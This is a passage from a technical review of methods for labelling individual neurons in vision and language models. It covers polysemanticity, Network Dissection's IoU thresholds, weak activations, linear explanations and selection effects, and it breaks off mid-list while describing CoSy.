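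Splitting a neuron does not prove that it was polysemantic. Dreyer and colleagues set the number of clusters in advance, usually to two, so their method splits even a neuron that represents one concept. Separate inputs can also represent the same concept. InceptionV1's dog-head neuron receives left-facing and right-facing heads from different earlier neurons, so this method might well split it. Both methods also start from a neuron's 100 strongest images, and would miss a second concept that produces only weaker activations.

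A sound split could, however, remove the 1/k limit. Researchers could make a separate firing mask for each virtual neuron and run Network Dissection on each mask. A perfect detector of cat faces and car fronts would then receive two labels, each with an IoU of 1.

### The case for mostly single-purpose neurons

In late 2026, several studies, most of them on language models, argued that polysemantic neurons are much less common than most researchers had assumed. Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's own neurons can represent its computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features can.

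Cammarata made the broadest argument in October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who co-authored *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, examined neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B. These neurons can have negative as well as positive activations, so the essay assesses the two sides, or "poles", of each neuron separately. By its preliminary estimate, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

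Cammarata points out that these percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing. Counting the poles separately also gives a higher figure than counting whole neurons, because a neuron that responds to one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two single-purpose poles. This makes no difference for most of the vision networks discussed here, which set negative activations to zero.

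Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in a technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They grouped each neuron's activations by which other neurons drive it and which use its output. Most neurons had either one group or one that mattered far more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

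They also found that they could remove the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's specialised blocks while raising its prediction error by only 2.9%, which supports judging neurons mainly by their strong activations. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), tested 23 language models and found that many need to keep a larger share of their activations. To stay within the same error limit, the Gemma 3 models had to keep 21.5% to 37.9% of their neurons for each word or word fragment. The reply did not test how many functions each neuron has.

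*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what a neuron adds to a language model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", although the unrelated topics make it look polysemantic.

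This result is compatible with a high rate of polysemantic neurons in concept-labelling studies, because concept labels describe what makes a neuron fire. Labelling the "John" neuron with a dataset that annotated software and scripture would still give it two unrelated concepts. Predicting when the neuron fires would require both, even if its effect on the output is simple to describe.

Only Cammarata's essay also presents new evidence from vision networks. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in architecture, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, but still did not combine unrelated things. In networks like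 these, labels that are too broad or too narrow would be more common than labels that leave out an unrelated concept.

The essay also disputes superposition as an explanation. Cammarata and Olah discovered the circuit that seemed to store a car feature among dog neurons. Cammarata now believes they misread it, because no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination. The essay proposes instead that neurons start with one concept and come to respond to adjacent ones during training. For example, a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

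If this is right, the things that share a neuron are less arbitrary than they seem, and a researcher might be able to find the connection. But this helps less when the neuron is given a single label. A label that mentioned only the letters "iy" would miss the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain them, even if the connection between the two is natural.

The retrained networks show that polysemantic neurons are not inevitable in vision models and that their number depends heavily on the architecture. These results don't establish how common such neurons are in the older networks that supply most of the evidence about concept labels. Cammarata agrees that InceptionV1's original design still produces messy deep layers when retrained. Mu and Andreas's 31% remains the more relevant estimate for the ResNet-18 trained on places, though it is uncertain because it depends on a judgement about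 what counts as unrelated.

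## Weaker activations that the label ignores

Network Dissection counts only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations as firing, so it treats the neuron as inactive at the other 99.5% of locations. In many networks a large share of these lower activations are zero, but the rest are nonzero values below the threshold. The network doesn't apply this threshold, and passes every activation to the next layer at its actual value.

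Weak activations can have a large effect. A ResNet averages each neuron's final activation map over the whole picture and calculates the class scores from these averages. Suppose a map has 49 locations and the firing threshold is 5. On one picture, a neuron has an activation of 6 at a single location and 0 elsewhere, which gives an average of 0.12. On another, it has an activation of 0.5 everywhere. The neuron never reaches the threshold on the second picture, but it affects the class scores about four times as much as on the first.

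Missing a neuron's weaker activations is a different problem from polysemanticity, although a neuron can have both. If a neuron responds equally strongly to cats and cars, both appear in the top 0.5%, and a formula with OR can describe them. If it responds strongly to snow and weakly to dogs, "snow" may be a perfect label for the top 0.5%, and no formula fitted to that range would include dogs. Weak activations may also mean nothing, and then little is lost by leaving them out of the label.

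### How much the strongest activations matter

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the images that activate it most. They set one neuron at a time to zero in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and recorded how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 images. They then added up the sizes of these changes, whether the neuron had helped or harmed the prediction.

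| Images that activate the neuron most | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last block | Share of effect, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.01% | 1.52% |
| Top 2% | 2.74% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| Top 10% | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| Top 50% | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

MILAN describes a neuron from its top 15 images, and CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100. Those 100 images have, on average, more than seven times the effect of a typical image, but they are too few to account for much of the total effect.

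These figures don't carry over exactly to Network Dissection, which ranks locations instead of images. With 49 locations per image, the top 0.5% of locations could come from as many as a quarter of the images. Setting a neuron to zero also probably overstates how much information its weak activations carry, because it removes the neuron's average level along with its variation. A neuron with the same activation on every image would seem to matter for all of them, even though it wouldn't help tell them apart.

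### A label for each activation range

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco replace the single threshold with five activation ranges. For each neuron, the method has three steps:

1. Sort all the non-zero activations into five groups with k-means, a procedure that puts each value in the group whose average is closest to it.
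2. For each group, make a firing mask from the pixels whose activation lies between the group's lowest and highest values.
3. Search for the formula of up to three concepts that has the highest IoU with each mask.

Ranges of equal size would have been simpler, but they could split the activations for one concept between two ranges. With 10 or 15 ranges, most of the extra labels repeated existing ones. The method is practical because the search first estimates an upper limit on each formula's IoU and skips formulas that cannot have the highest IoU. On average it calculated the exact IoU of 129 formulas instead of 39,656, which cut the time for one range from about an hour to less than two minutes.

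La Rosa and colleagues applied the method to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on images of places, using ADE20K's annotations. Neuron 368 had unrelated labels in different activation ranges, including windmills, closets and amusement parks. The numbers below and the order of the three concepts are invented to show how a single threshold would affect the labelling of such a neuron in a dataset of 10,000 pixels.

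| Concept | Pixels | Activation on each pixel | Share of the neuron's total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| windmill | 50 | 9 | 16% |
| closet | 300 | 4 | 42% |
| amusement park | 600 | 2 | 42% |

With the threshold at the top 0.5%, only the 50 windmill pixels count as firing. The label "windmill" has a perfect IoU of 1, even though windmills account for only 16% of the neuron's total activation. Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. If all 950 pixels counted as firing, the IoU would be 0.63 for "amusement park", 0.32 for "closet" and 0.05 for "windmill", so the best label would be "amusement park", which omits the other two concepts. Labelling separate activation ranges gives each concept its own label.

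Neuron 455 responds to streets in every activation range, but the labels name more specific contexts as the activation rises. A label based only on the top range would be true but too narrow, like the label "bullring" for a neuron that responds to most sports fields. La Rosa and colleagues call this increase in specificity progressive specialisation. In networks that set negative activations to zero, they found that lower ranges tended to match general things such as buildings and sky, while higher ranges tended to match more specific objects. The weaker activations often surrounded the object that the stronger ones covered.

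Some of this pattern may come from enlarging the activation map. If a location with an activation of 9 lies next to one with 0, interpolation fills the gap with values such as 7, 5 and 3. These pixels form a band around the object and fall into the middle and lower ranges, so the labels for those ranges could name the object's surroundings even if the neuron doesn't respond to them.

### Default labels

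The results for the ResNet-18 look odd at first, because the labels fit the weakest activations best:

| Range | Mean IoU | Share of the range's pixels that the label covers | Neurons with an unspecialised label | Predictions changed by removing the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 54% | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 0% | 11.6% |
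| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 22% | 0% | 13.8% |
| Top 0.5% only | 0.08 | 15% | not measured | 12.9% |

The labels in the weakest range were mostly combinations of colours and very common things, such as "black OR blue OR grey" or "black OR blue OR sky", and the same few labels recurred for many neurons. To find out why, La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, whose weights are random, and found labels of this kind in every range. These are therefore "default labels", which the search returns when the activations have no particular connection to any concept. A range with a default label counts as unspecialised. For 128 randomly chosen neurons, 93% of the weakest ranges were unspecialised, compared with none of the two strongest.

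A default label can have a high IoU because its mask and the neuron's mask are both large. Suppose a neuron's activations fall within a given range on a random 34% of pixels, and a label covers 54%. By chance, the two masks would overlap on about 18% of all pixels and together cover about 70%, which gives an IoU of 0.26. If the activations fell within the range on a random 0.5% of pixels instead, the same label would score only 0.005. The usual cut-off of 0.04 therefore cannot rule out chance matches for a wide range of weak activations. Labels from an untrained network provide examples of meaningless matches.

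Whether a label is specialised depends on how close the activations are to zero. La Rosa and colleagues also tested a layer of a DenseNet-161 that keeps negative activations, so zero falls near the middle of the scale. In that layer, 95% of the labels in the middle range were unspecialised, compared with 5% in both the lowest and highest ranges. Strongly negative activations therefore had specialised labels too, and Network Dissection would miss these activations because it keeps only the highest values.

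A neuron's activations may be meaningful even if it gets a default label. The neuron may be responding weakly to something that the dataset doesn't name, in which case the search can't find a better label.

### How many neurons are polysemantic over the whole range?

La Rosa and colleagues inspected the labels of 128 neurons and judged about 85% of the neurons to be polysemantic across all five activation ranges. The remaining 15% or so had related labels at every level of activation. Mu and Andreas had found 31% of neurons to be polysemantic in the top range. La Rosa and colleagues warn that their judgments are subjective and their figures are only an indication.

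The count also depends on the definition. The paper leaves a neuron out of the count only if the labels of all its ranges are related. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiment, La Rosa (2024) ignores default labels and checks whether each remaining label is coherent in itself. Read literally, this rule could leave out a neuron with the labels "windmill", "closet" and "amusement park", because each names one thing.

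Much of the rise from 31% to 85% could come from giving each neuron more labels. Excluding default labels, a neuron has between three and four labels on average. If each label had an independent 31% chance of combining unrelated concepts, between 67% and 77% of neurons would have at least one such label. This estimate is rough because labels for the same neuron are unlikely to be independent. Still, the higher figure doesn't show that weak activations are more muddled than strong ones.

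### Does the network use its weak activations?

Weaker activations in the middle ranges also affect the network's predictions, so they are not just noise, and a label for the top 0.5% doesn't cover everything that matters. The evidence is an experiment in La Rosa's thesis, shown in the last column of the table above. La Rosa removed the activations in one range from the network's last convolutional layer and counted how many predictions changed. Removing any of the middle ranges changed about as many predictions as removing the top 0.5%.

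This rules out the strong form of the objection, because removing weaker activations would not change predictions if the network used only its highest ones. It doesn't show that the network uses weak activations to represent the concepts in their labels. Removing the weakest range still changed 9.7% of predictions, even though 93% of its labels were defaults. Many small changes may together change a close prediction, whatever the activations represent. The weaker ranges probably also contain many more activations than the strongest, so each weak activation would matter less. Removing the same number of randomly chosen activations would have been a useful comparison.

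Whether a label can safely ignore weak activations may also depend on the network. Tigges and colleagues' language model lost little performance when they removed most of the activations in its specialised blocks, starting with the weakest. Ignoring weak activations would be much easier to defend for a model like that than for the ResNet-18.

### Labels that predict the whole activation

Instead of dividing the activations into ranges, Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron with a weighted sum of concepts, which they call a linear explanation:

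predicted activation = w₁ P(c₁ | x) + w₂ P(c₂ | x) + …

P(c | x) is the probability that concept c is present in image x, and the weight w is how much the concept raises the neuron's activation. The probabilities come either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that judges each concept separately, so it can detect several in one image.

The method first fits weights for the whole vocabulary, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. It then builds a short list one concept at a time. At each step it tries the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and adds the one that most improves the prediction. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if another concept would add too little. On a ResNet-50, the SigLIP version used an average of 4.7 concepts per neuron.

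Neuron 136 in the last block of that network has an explanation that begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. Its strongest activations are mostly for pictures of snow and skiing, but its weaker ones are mostly for dogs and similar animals. Methods that look only at the top images miss these weaker activations. A weighted sum can express the difference directly. If "dog" had a hypothetical weight of 0.8, the predicted activation would be 0.8 for a dog, 1.97 for a sled and 2.77 for a dog pulling a sled. Neuron 140 is less of a mixture, since it responds to different kinds of bird at different strengths.

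A weighted sum of concepts cannot describe every neuron. If a neuron's activation is 2 when a bed and a window appear together, and 0 when either appears alone, no pair of weights fits all three cases, but a formula with AND does. Linear explanations also predict one average activation per image and ignore where in the image the neuron is active. Ignoring location matters little in a ResNet's last block, because the network averages over locations there, but Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that it makes neurons in earlier layers harder to explain.

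Oikarinen and Weng tested the explanations by using them to predict activations on images they had held back, then correlating the predictions with the actual activations. They used a different SigLIP model to estimate which concepts were present in each image. For methods that produce a single label, the prediction was the probability that the labelled concept was present.

| Method | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | ResNet-18 trained on places |
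|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.156 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.204 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.221 |
| Linear explanation, human labels | 0.292 | 0.339 |
| Linear explanation, SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.437 |

The square of a correlation gives the share of variation the prediction accounts for. For the ResNet-50, that share is about 14% for the best method and 1.5% for Network Dissection. The comparison favours linear explanations in two ways, since they can use several concepts and the SigLIP version comes from a model related to the one that scores it. The version with human labels lacks the second advantage but still scores well above the older methods.

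Oikarinen and Weng also replaced each neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much this changed the ResNet-50's output. They used a scale where 0 is no better than always predicting the neuron's average activation and 1 is a perfect replacement. The SigLIP version scored 0.073 and Network Dissection scored 0.017, so even the better explanations leave out most of what the neuron contributes.

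### Asking people about more than the top images

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, ran a similar comparison with human judges. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a label and 15 images at a time and selected those that showed the labelled concept. The label's score was the correlation between these judgments and the neuron's activations across all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In a 2025 evaluation, Oikarinen and colleagues had found that correlation passes basic sanity checks that many common scores fail.

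Collecting judgments on every image would have cost about $600 for a single label. The researchers instead showed workers mainly the images likely to affect the correlation most, which they identified from the neuron's activations and SigLIP's guesses about the concept. They corrected for the uneven selection by giving less weight to images that were more likely to be chosen, so an image ten times as likely to be chosen counted a tenth as much. This method cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

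Using Bayes' rule to combine the ratings also cut the number needed by a factor of about three. Workers made mistakes about 23% of the time. Suppose a concept appears in 5% of images, and two of three workers say it is present in one image. A majority vote would accept this, but Bayes' rule gives a probability of only 15%, because false alarms are common when a concept is rare. If all three say yes, the probability rises to 66%.

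Together, these changes cut the study's estimated cost from about $90,000 to $2,160. That paid for three ratings of each of 180 images for 1,000 labels. The labels came from five methods, each applied to 100 neurons in each of two networks. The researchers had chosen these methods in an automated round scored by SigLIP. Network Dissection was not among them, so it has no score from human judges. Every method could give a neuron only one concept or description.

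| Method | Automated, ResNet-50 | Automated, ViT-B/16 | Human ratings, ResNet-50 | Human ratings, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanation, SigLIP | 0.241 | 0.297 | 0.126 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 | 0.102 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.064 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.105 | 0.101 | 0.069 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.088 | 0.056 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.034 | not tested | not tested |
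| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 | not tested | not tested |

Bai and colleagues' Describe-and-Dissect writes free-form descriptions of neurons, and MAIA is another method based on a language model. Both did worse overall than CLIP-Dissect, which uses a simple word list. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this partly to their focus on the images that activate a neuron most, which makes their descriptions too specific.

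The study attributes the success of linear explanations to the same cause, calling them the only method tested that was designed to explain the entire range of activations. This is plausible but not established, because INVERT's score also compares images across the whole range, and it did worse than CLIP-Dissect on all four measures in the table, though only slightly on the ResNet-50. Linear explanations based on human labels also scored slightly below CLIP-Dissect on the ResNet-50 in the automated round, at 0.179. The choice of concepts and the model that detects them seem to matter as well.

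The lead over CLIP-Dissect is also uncertain. According to the study's supplement, it was not statistically significant in either network when the researchers used only the human ratings. It became significant when they used SigLIP's guesses as the starting probabilities for Bayes' rule, which raised the scores of linear explanations to 0.180 and 0.245. But SigLIP had also helped to produce those explanations, so its guesses may share their mistakes. The workers often disagreed, which makes small differences hard to detect.

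Labelling several ranges did not close the gap. In a separate automated test on the ResNet-50, Clustered Compositional Explanations scored 0.151 with up to 15 concepts per neuron, compared with 0.140 for a formula of up to three concepts fitted to the top range alone. Both methods took their concepts from Broden, which has few of the animal species that ImageNet networks learn to recognise, and labelling more ranges can't add concepts that the dataset lacks.

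For the same reason, the supplement warns against treating Network Dissection's low scores as a general verdict. The method might do better on networks trained on places and on earlier layers, which Broden's labels suit better. The ViT's neurons also have only one activation per image, so the researchers had to copy it to every location to apply the method. Oikarinen and Weng's results for the ResNet-18 trained on places support the warning. Network Dissection scored 0.204 there, close to CLIP-Dissect's 0.221, although both scored far below the linear explanations, at 0.437.

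## High scores that do not mark a true match

A spurious match is a label that has the highest score, or passes the 0.04 cut-off, although the neuron doesn't track the concept. A neuron tracks a concept if it keeps responding more to the concept than to other things on new images, even when the concept appears without its usual surroundings. Most of the faulty labels described so far are at least partly true. For example, a neuron labelled "bullring" does respond to bullrings, but also to other sports fields.

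Spurious matches can arise in several ways. The cut-off may be so lenient that a slight overlap passes. The method may choose from more than a thousand scores and pick one that is high by chance. The neuron may also respond to something else that usually appears alongside the concept.

### A lenient cut-off

Suppose that a neuron fires on 50 of 10,000 pixels, that annotators have marked 200 pixels as showing a concept, and that 10 pixels lie in both masks. Then

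IoU = 10 / (50 + 200 − 10) ≈ 0.042

This neuron counts as a detector, although 80% of its firing falls outside the concept and it doesn't fire on 95% of the concept's pixels. If the concept covered only 50 pixels, an overlap of 4 pixels would be enough (4 / 96 ≈ 0.042), and 92% of the firing would fall outside it.

The overlap in the first case is still larger than chance would produce. The concept covers 2% of the pixels, so if the neuron fired at random, about 1 of its 50 firing pixels would fall on the concept, but 10 did. However, neighbouring pixels are not independent evidence, because the method enlarges a coarse activation map and turns each location into a patch of pixels. All 10 pixels could therefore come from one photograph.

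A stricter cut-off would remove many weak matches but also some useful ones. The airplane neuron described earlier has an IoU of only 0.09, yet its activation separates airplane pictures from others fairly well. Because the sizes of the two masks also limit the IoU, no single cut-off can separate true matches from spurious ones.

### The best of 1,197 scores

Every measured score contains some error, because the probe dataset is only a sample of possible images. Choosing the highest score favours concepts whose scores are too high by chance, which is called a selection effect.

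Suppose a neuron's true IoU is 0.02 for every one of Broden's 1,197 concepts, and the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.007. A concept chosen in advance would score above 0.04 about 0.2% of the time, but at least one of the 1,197 would do so about 92% of the time. The best score would average about 0.043. If researchers scored the top-scoring concept again on new images, its IoU would fall to about 0.02. Real concepts have different true scores and correlated errors, so these numbers only illustrate the effect.

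Yan and colleagues' limit on the error in an IoU score depends on the number of candidate concepts. The table uses their formula to show, for lists of candidates of different lengths, how many images are needed to keep every error below 0.01 with 95% probability. It counts only images in which the neuron fires or the concept is present.

| Candidates | Images needed |
|---|---|
| 1 concept, chosen in advance | 18,000 |
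| 1,197 concepts (Broden) | 54,000 |
| 20,000 common words | 68,000 |
| 15 billion formulas of up to three names | 136,000 |

The requirement grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Yan and colleagues also show that the winner's true score is at most twice the error limit below the best true score on the list. With a limit of 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.02, which is still a lot when many scores are close to 0.04.

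The usual remedy is to choose the label on one set of images and score it on another. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend this for all evaluations of neuron labels. Bootstrap resampling, described earlier, can show that a label is unstable, but it reuses the images that produced the label's high score.

### Concepts that occur together

New images from the same source don't help if two concepts almost always appear together. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs with labels for whole images, of which 50 show both a tap and a sink, 2 show only a tap, and 2 show only a sink. A neuron that fires on every tap and nothing else has an IoU of 1 for "tap" and 50 / 54, or 0.93, for "sink". If it missed the two photographs with only a tap and fired by mistake on the two with only a sink, the scores would swap and its label would be "sink", so the label depends on four photographs out of 1,000.

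Pixel-level masks make a neuron that responds to taps less likely to score highly for "sink", because the two objects occupy different pixels. The masks help less when the activation map is so coarse that one location covers both objects. They don't help with Broden's scene labels, which cover the whole image, so the activations of a neuron that responds to beds will overlap with "bedroom" wherever the bed is.

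More photographs of bathrooms would make the scores more precise but would not show whether the neuron responds to sinks or to taps. That requires pictures of sinks without taps and taps without sinks. Bai, Iyer and colleagues generate new images partly for this reason in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024). Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, writes five candidate descriptions for a neuron, makes ten pictures from each, and uses the neuron's activations on these pictures to help choose a description.

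### Does the score favour the right label?

Some scores would choose a poor label even with unlimited images. The "pet" neuron from the first section, which fires on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo, shows how:

| Label | Share of the firing that falls on the concept | Share of the concept on which the neuron fires | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
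| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first share cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the second cannot distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests, both of which start with the correct concept for a neuron. The missing-labels test deletes about half of the concept's labels at random to imitate a concept that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until the concept is about twice as common, to imitate one that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests.

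Suppose a concept appears in 10 of 10,000 images and a neuron fires on exactly those 10. Deleting five of the labels cuts the IoU from 1 to 0.5. Accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron and the labels agree, falls only from 100% to 99.95%, because they still agree on the 9,990 images without the concept. Most of the failures occur because the scores, like accuracy, are insensitive to mistakes about rare concepts.

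Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on 18 scores, using neurons from vision and language models as well as simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in every version of the tests. These are some of the results for real neurons:

| Score | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when there are extra labels | Passes |
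|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the firing that falls on the concept | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Share of the concept on which the neuron fires | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| AUC, as INVERT uses it | 52.8% | 99.99% | no |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
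| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |

Of the 18 scores, only the five that pass in this table passed clearly. F1 combines the two shares differently from IoU but always ranks labels in the same order. AUPRC combines them across many thresholds, while correlation and cosine similarity use the activations without a threshold. The result for WPMI, the type of score used in CLIP-Dissect and MILAN, was inconclusive because it depended on the settings.

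IoU is therefore a sound choice by this standard, though not the best one. In a further test on neurons with known concepts, Oikarinen and colleagues measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88 and IoU 0.81. The researchers suspect that IoU loses useful information by reducing activations to "firing" and "not firing".

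Passing these tests doesn't make an individual match good. In the first worked example, where the IoU is 0.042, deleting half of the concept's labels would lower the score to about 0.034, and doubling them at random would lower it to about 0.025. IoU passes both tests, even though the label describes only a fifth of the neuron's firing. The tests compare a concept with damaged versions of itself and don't check whether it describes the neuron well, so a score that passes them will still rank one label highest when every label on the list is poor. Oikarinen and colleagues treat passing as necessary but not sufficient.

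### A word that beats every method

A score also needs a baseline, as Bai and colleagues found when they compared labels with human descriptions. They used MILANNOTATIONS, which has three human descriptions per neuron, and selected 103 neurons in a ResNet-152 for which at least two of the descriptions were similar. They then measured how close each method's labels were in meaning to the human descriptions, and included a baseline that labelled every neuron "depictions".

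| Measure of similarity | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect | "depictions" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.770 | 0.739 | 0.777 | 0.786 |
| MPNet | 0.139 | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.250 |
| BERTScore | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.849 | 0.854 |

Averaged over the network's layers, the constant label "depictions" beat every method on all three measures, even though it gives no information about any particular neuron. It scores well because people often described the same neuron quite differently, and a vague word is moderately close to all of their descriptions. By the MPNet measure, the human descriptions of a neuron were less similar to one another (0.122) than to "depictions".

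Bai and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use this collection to judge labels. Without the baseline, a CLIP similarity of 0.777 would look like good agreement, and Describe-and-Dissect would look like the best method on two of the three measures. Other comparisons could have the same problem. A simple precaution is to shuffle the labels among the neurons and score them again. If the scores hardly change, they don't depend on which neuron a label belongs to.

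### Tests on new photographs

In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) labelled 64 neurons in a late layer of a ResNet50V2 they had trained to recognise ten kinds of scene, then tested the labels on new images. For each neuron, they picked two groups from 1,370 ADE20K images, those that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. A program then searched about two million Wikipedia categories for a label that separated the groups, scoring each label by the share of these images it put in the right group.

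Every active neuron got a label with a score above 0.96. Dalal and colleagues then searched Google Images for each label and ran the network on the results. They considered a label confirmed if at least 80% of its images activated the neuron, and only 20 labels met this threshold.

| Neuron | Label | Score on the original images | Activated by pictures for its own label | Activated by pictures for other labels |
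|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | open fireplace, coffee table | 0.992 | 88.5% | 16.4% |
| 1 | crosswalk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| 43 | central reservation | 0.986 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| 46 | casserole | 0.999 | 45.2% | 36.4% |
| 6 | dishcloth, toaster | 0.999 | 16.0% | 39.1% |
| 58 | plank, casserole | 0.998 | 3.8% | 3.9% |

Neuron 58's label scored 0.998, but only 3 of 80 new pictures of planks and casseroles activated the neuron, about the same share as for other pictures. Neuron 6 responded less often to pictures matching its label than to other pictures. Choosing labels from such a large pool probably contributed to these failures, but so did the score. The score is a form of accuracy, so when few images activate a neuron strongly, a label that fits none of them can still score high.

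The confirmation rule is flawed because it ignores pictures for other labels. "Central reservation" passed even though 85% of those pictures also activated the neuron. Far fewer of the other pictures activated the crosswalk neuron, but they included roads with cars and fire hydrants, so the neuron may respond to streets more generally.

The percentages probably measure the share of pictures with any activation above zero, which is how a follow-up study describes the same figures. The paper instead gives the threshold for activation as 80% of the neuron's maximum, or 8.72. This can't be right, because 91% of a second set of crosswalk pictures supposedly reached that threshold, although their median activation was only 4.13.

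That follow-up, by Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, looks at the pictures that the confirmation rule ignores. It defines a label's error margin as the share of images without the concept that activate the neuron. Neuron 62, labelled "buffet", had some activation on 83.6% of buffet pictures. Its error margin depends heavily on the threshold:

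| Activation above | Google images without a buffet | ADE20K images without a buffet |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 32.7% | 40.1% |
| 20% of the maximum | 12.4% | 25.8% |
| 40% of the maximum | 3.7% | 9.5% |
| 60% of the maximum | 0.8% | 1.8% |

The ADE20K column checks whether margins from Google Images hold for other pictures. For this neuron they don't, because the error rate is higher at every threshold. Across all 33 labels or groups of labels, the ADE20K rate was significantly lower for 13 at the lowest threshold and for 23 at the highest. Dalal and colleagues then ran another test on only the labels that had passed, and took its result as further support. This is another selection effect, because they had chosen those labels for their lower rates in the same data.

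They also interpret the margin too favourably. They suggest that an activation above 20% of the maximum would indicate a buffet and be wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But 12.4% is the share of non-buffet images that activate the neuron above that threshold, not the share of such activations that are mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images show a buffet. The neuron would pass the threshold on at most 84 of these and on about 1,225 of the other 9,900, so around 94% of the activations above the threshold would be mistakes. The probability that a concept is present when the neuron fires depends on how common the concept is, so it can't be calculated from an error margin alone.

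Requiring several neurons to be active at once reduced false alarms. Three neurons labelled "skyscraper" each had some activation on more than half of the pictures without skyscrapers. All three were active on only 29% of those pictures, compared with 95% of skyscraper pictures. When each neuron's activation had to exceed 20% of its maximum, false alarms fell to 3%. A label that is unreliable for a single neuron can therefore still describe what a group of neurons has in common.

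Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with an InceptionV3 network and SUN2012, another scene dataset. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons. In a statistical test on held-out images, 29 of the 32 had significantly higher activations for their own labels than for other labels.

One of the confirmed neurons, labelled "snowy mountain", is active on 95% of snowy-mountain pictures and 53% of other pictures. Its median activation is 5.99 for snowy mountains and 0.23 for the rest, so a higher threshold would separate the two groups much better. "Cars" is a weaker label for neuron 28, whose medians are 1.58 for cars and 1.03 for other pictures. The label passed the confirmation rule with 97.5%, but the difference from other pictures was not significant.

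A significant result shows only that the neuron tends to respond more to the labelled concept than to a mixture of other things. That would also be true if the neuron responded to something that often accompanies the concept. Neuron 60, for example, has the confirmed label "broccoli, cheese", but it could be responding to plates, tables or food in general. Finding out would require testing it on pictures chosen to separate these possibilities.

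### Tests on generated images

Search engines return whatever pictures exist, whereas a text-to-image model can draw a label on request. *CoSy* uses this to score labels in three steps:

1. Give the label to an image generator and make a set of pictures, for example 50.
2. Record the neuron's average activation on each picture, and on a control set of ordinary photographs.
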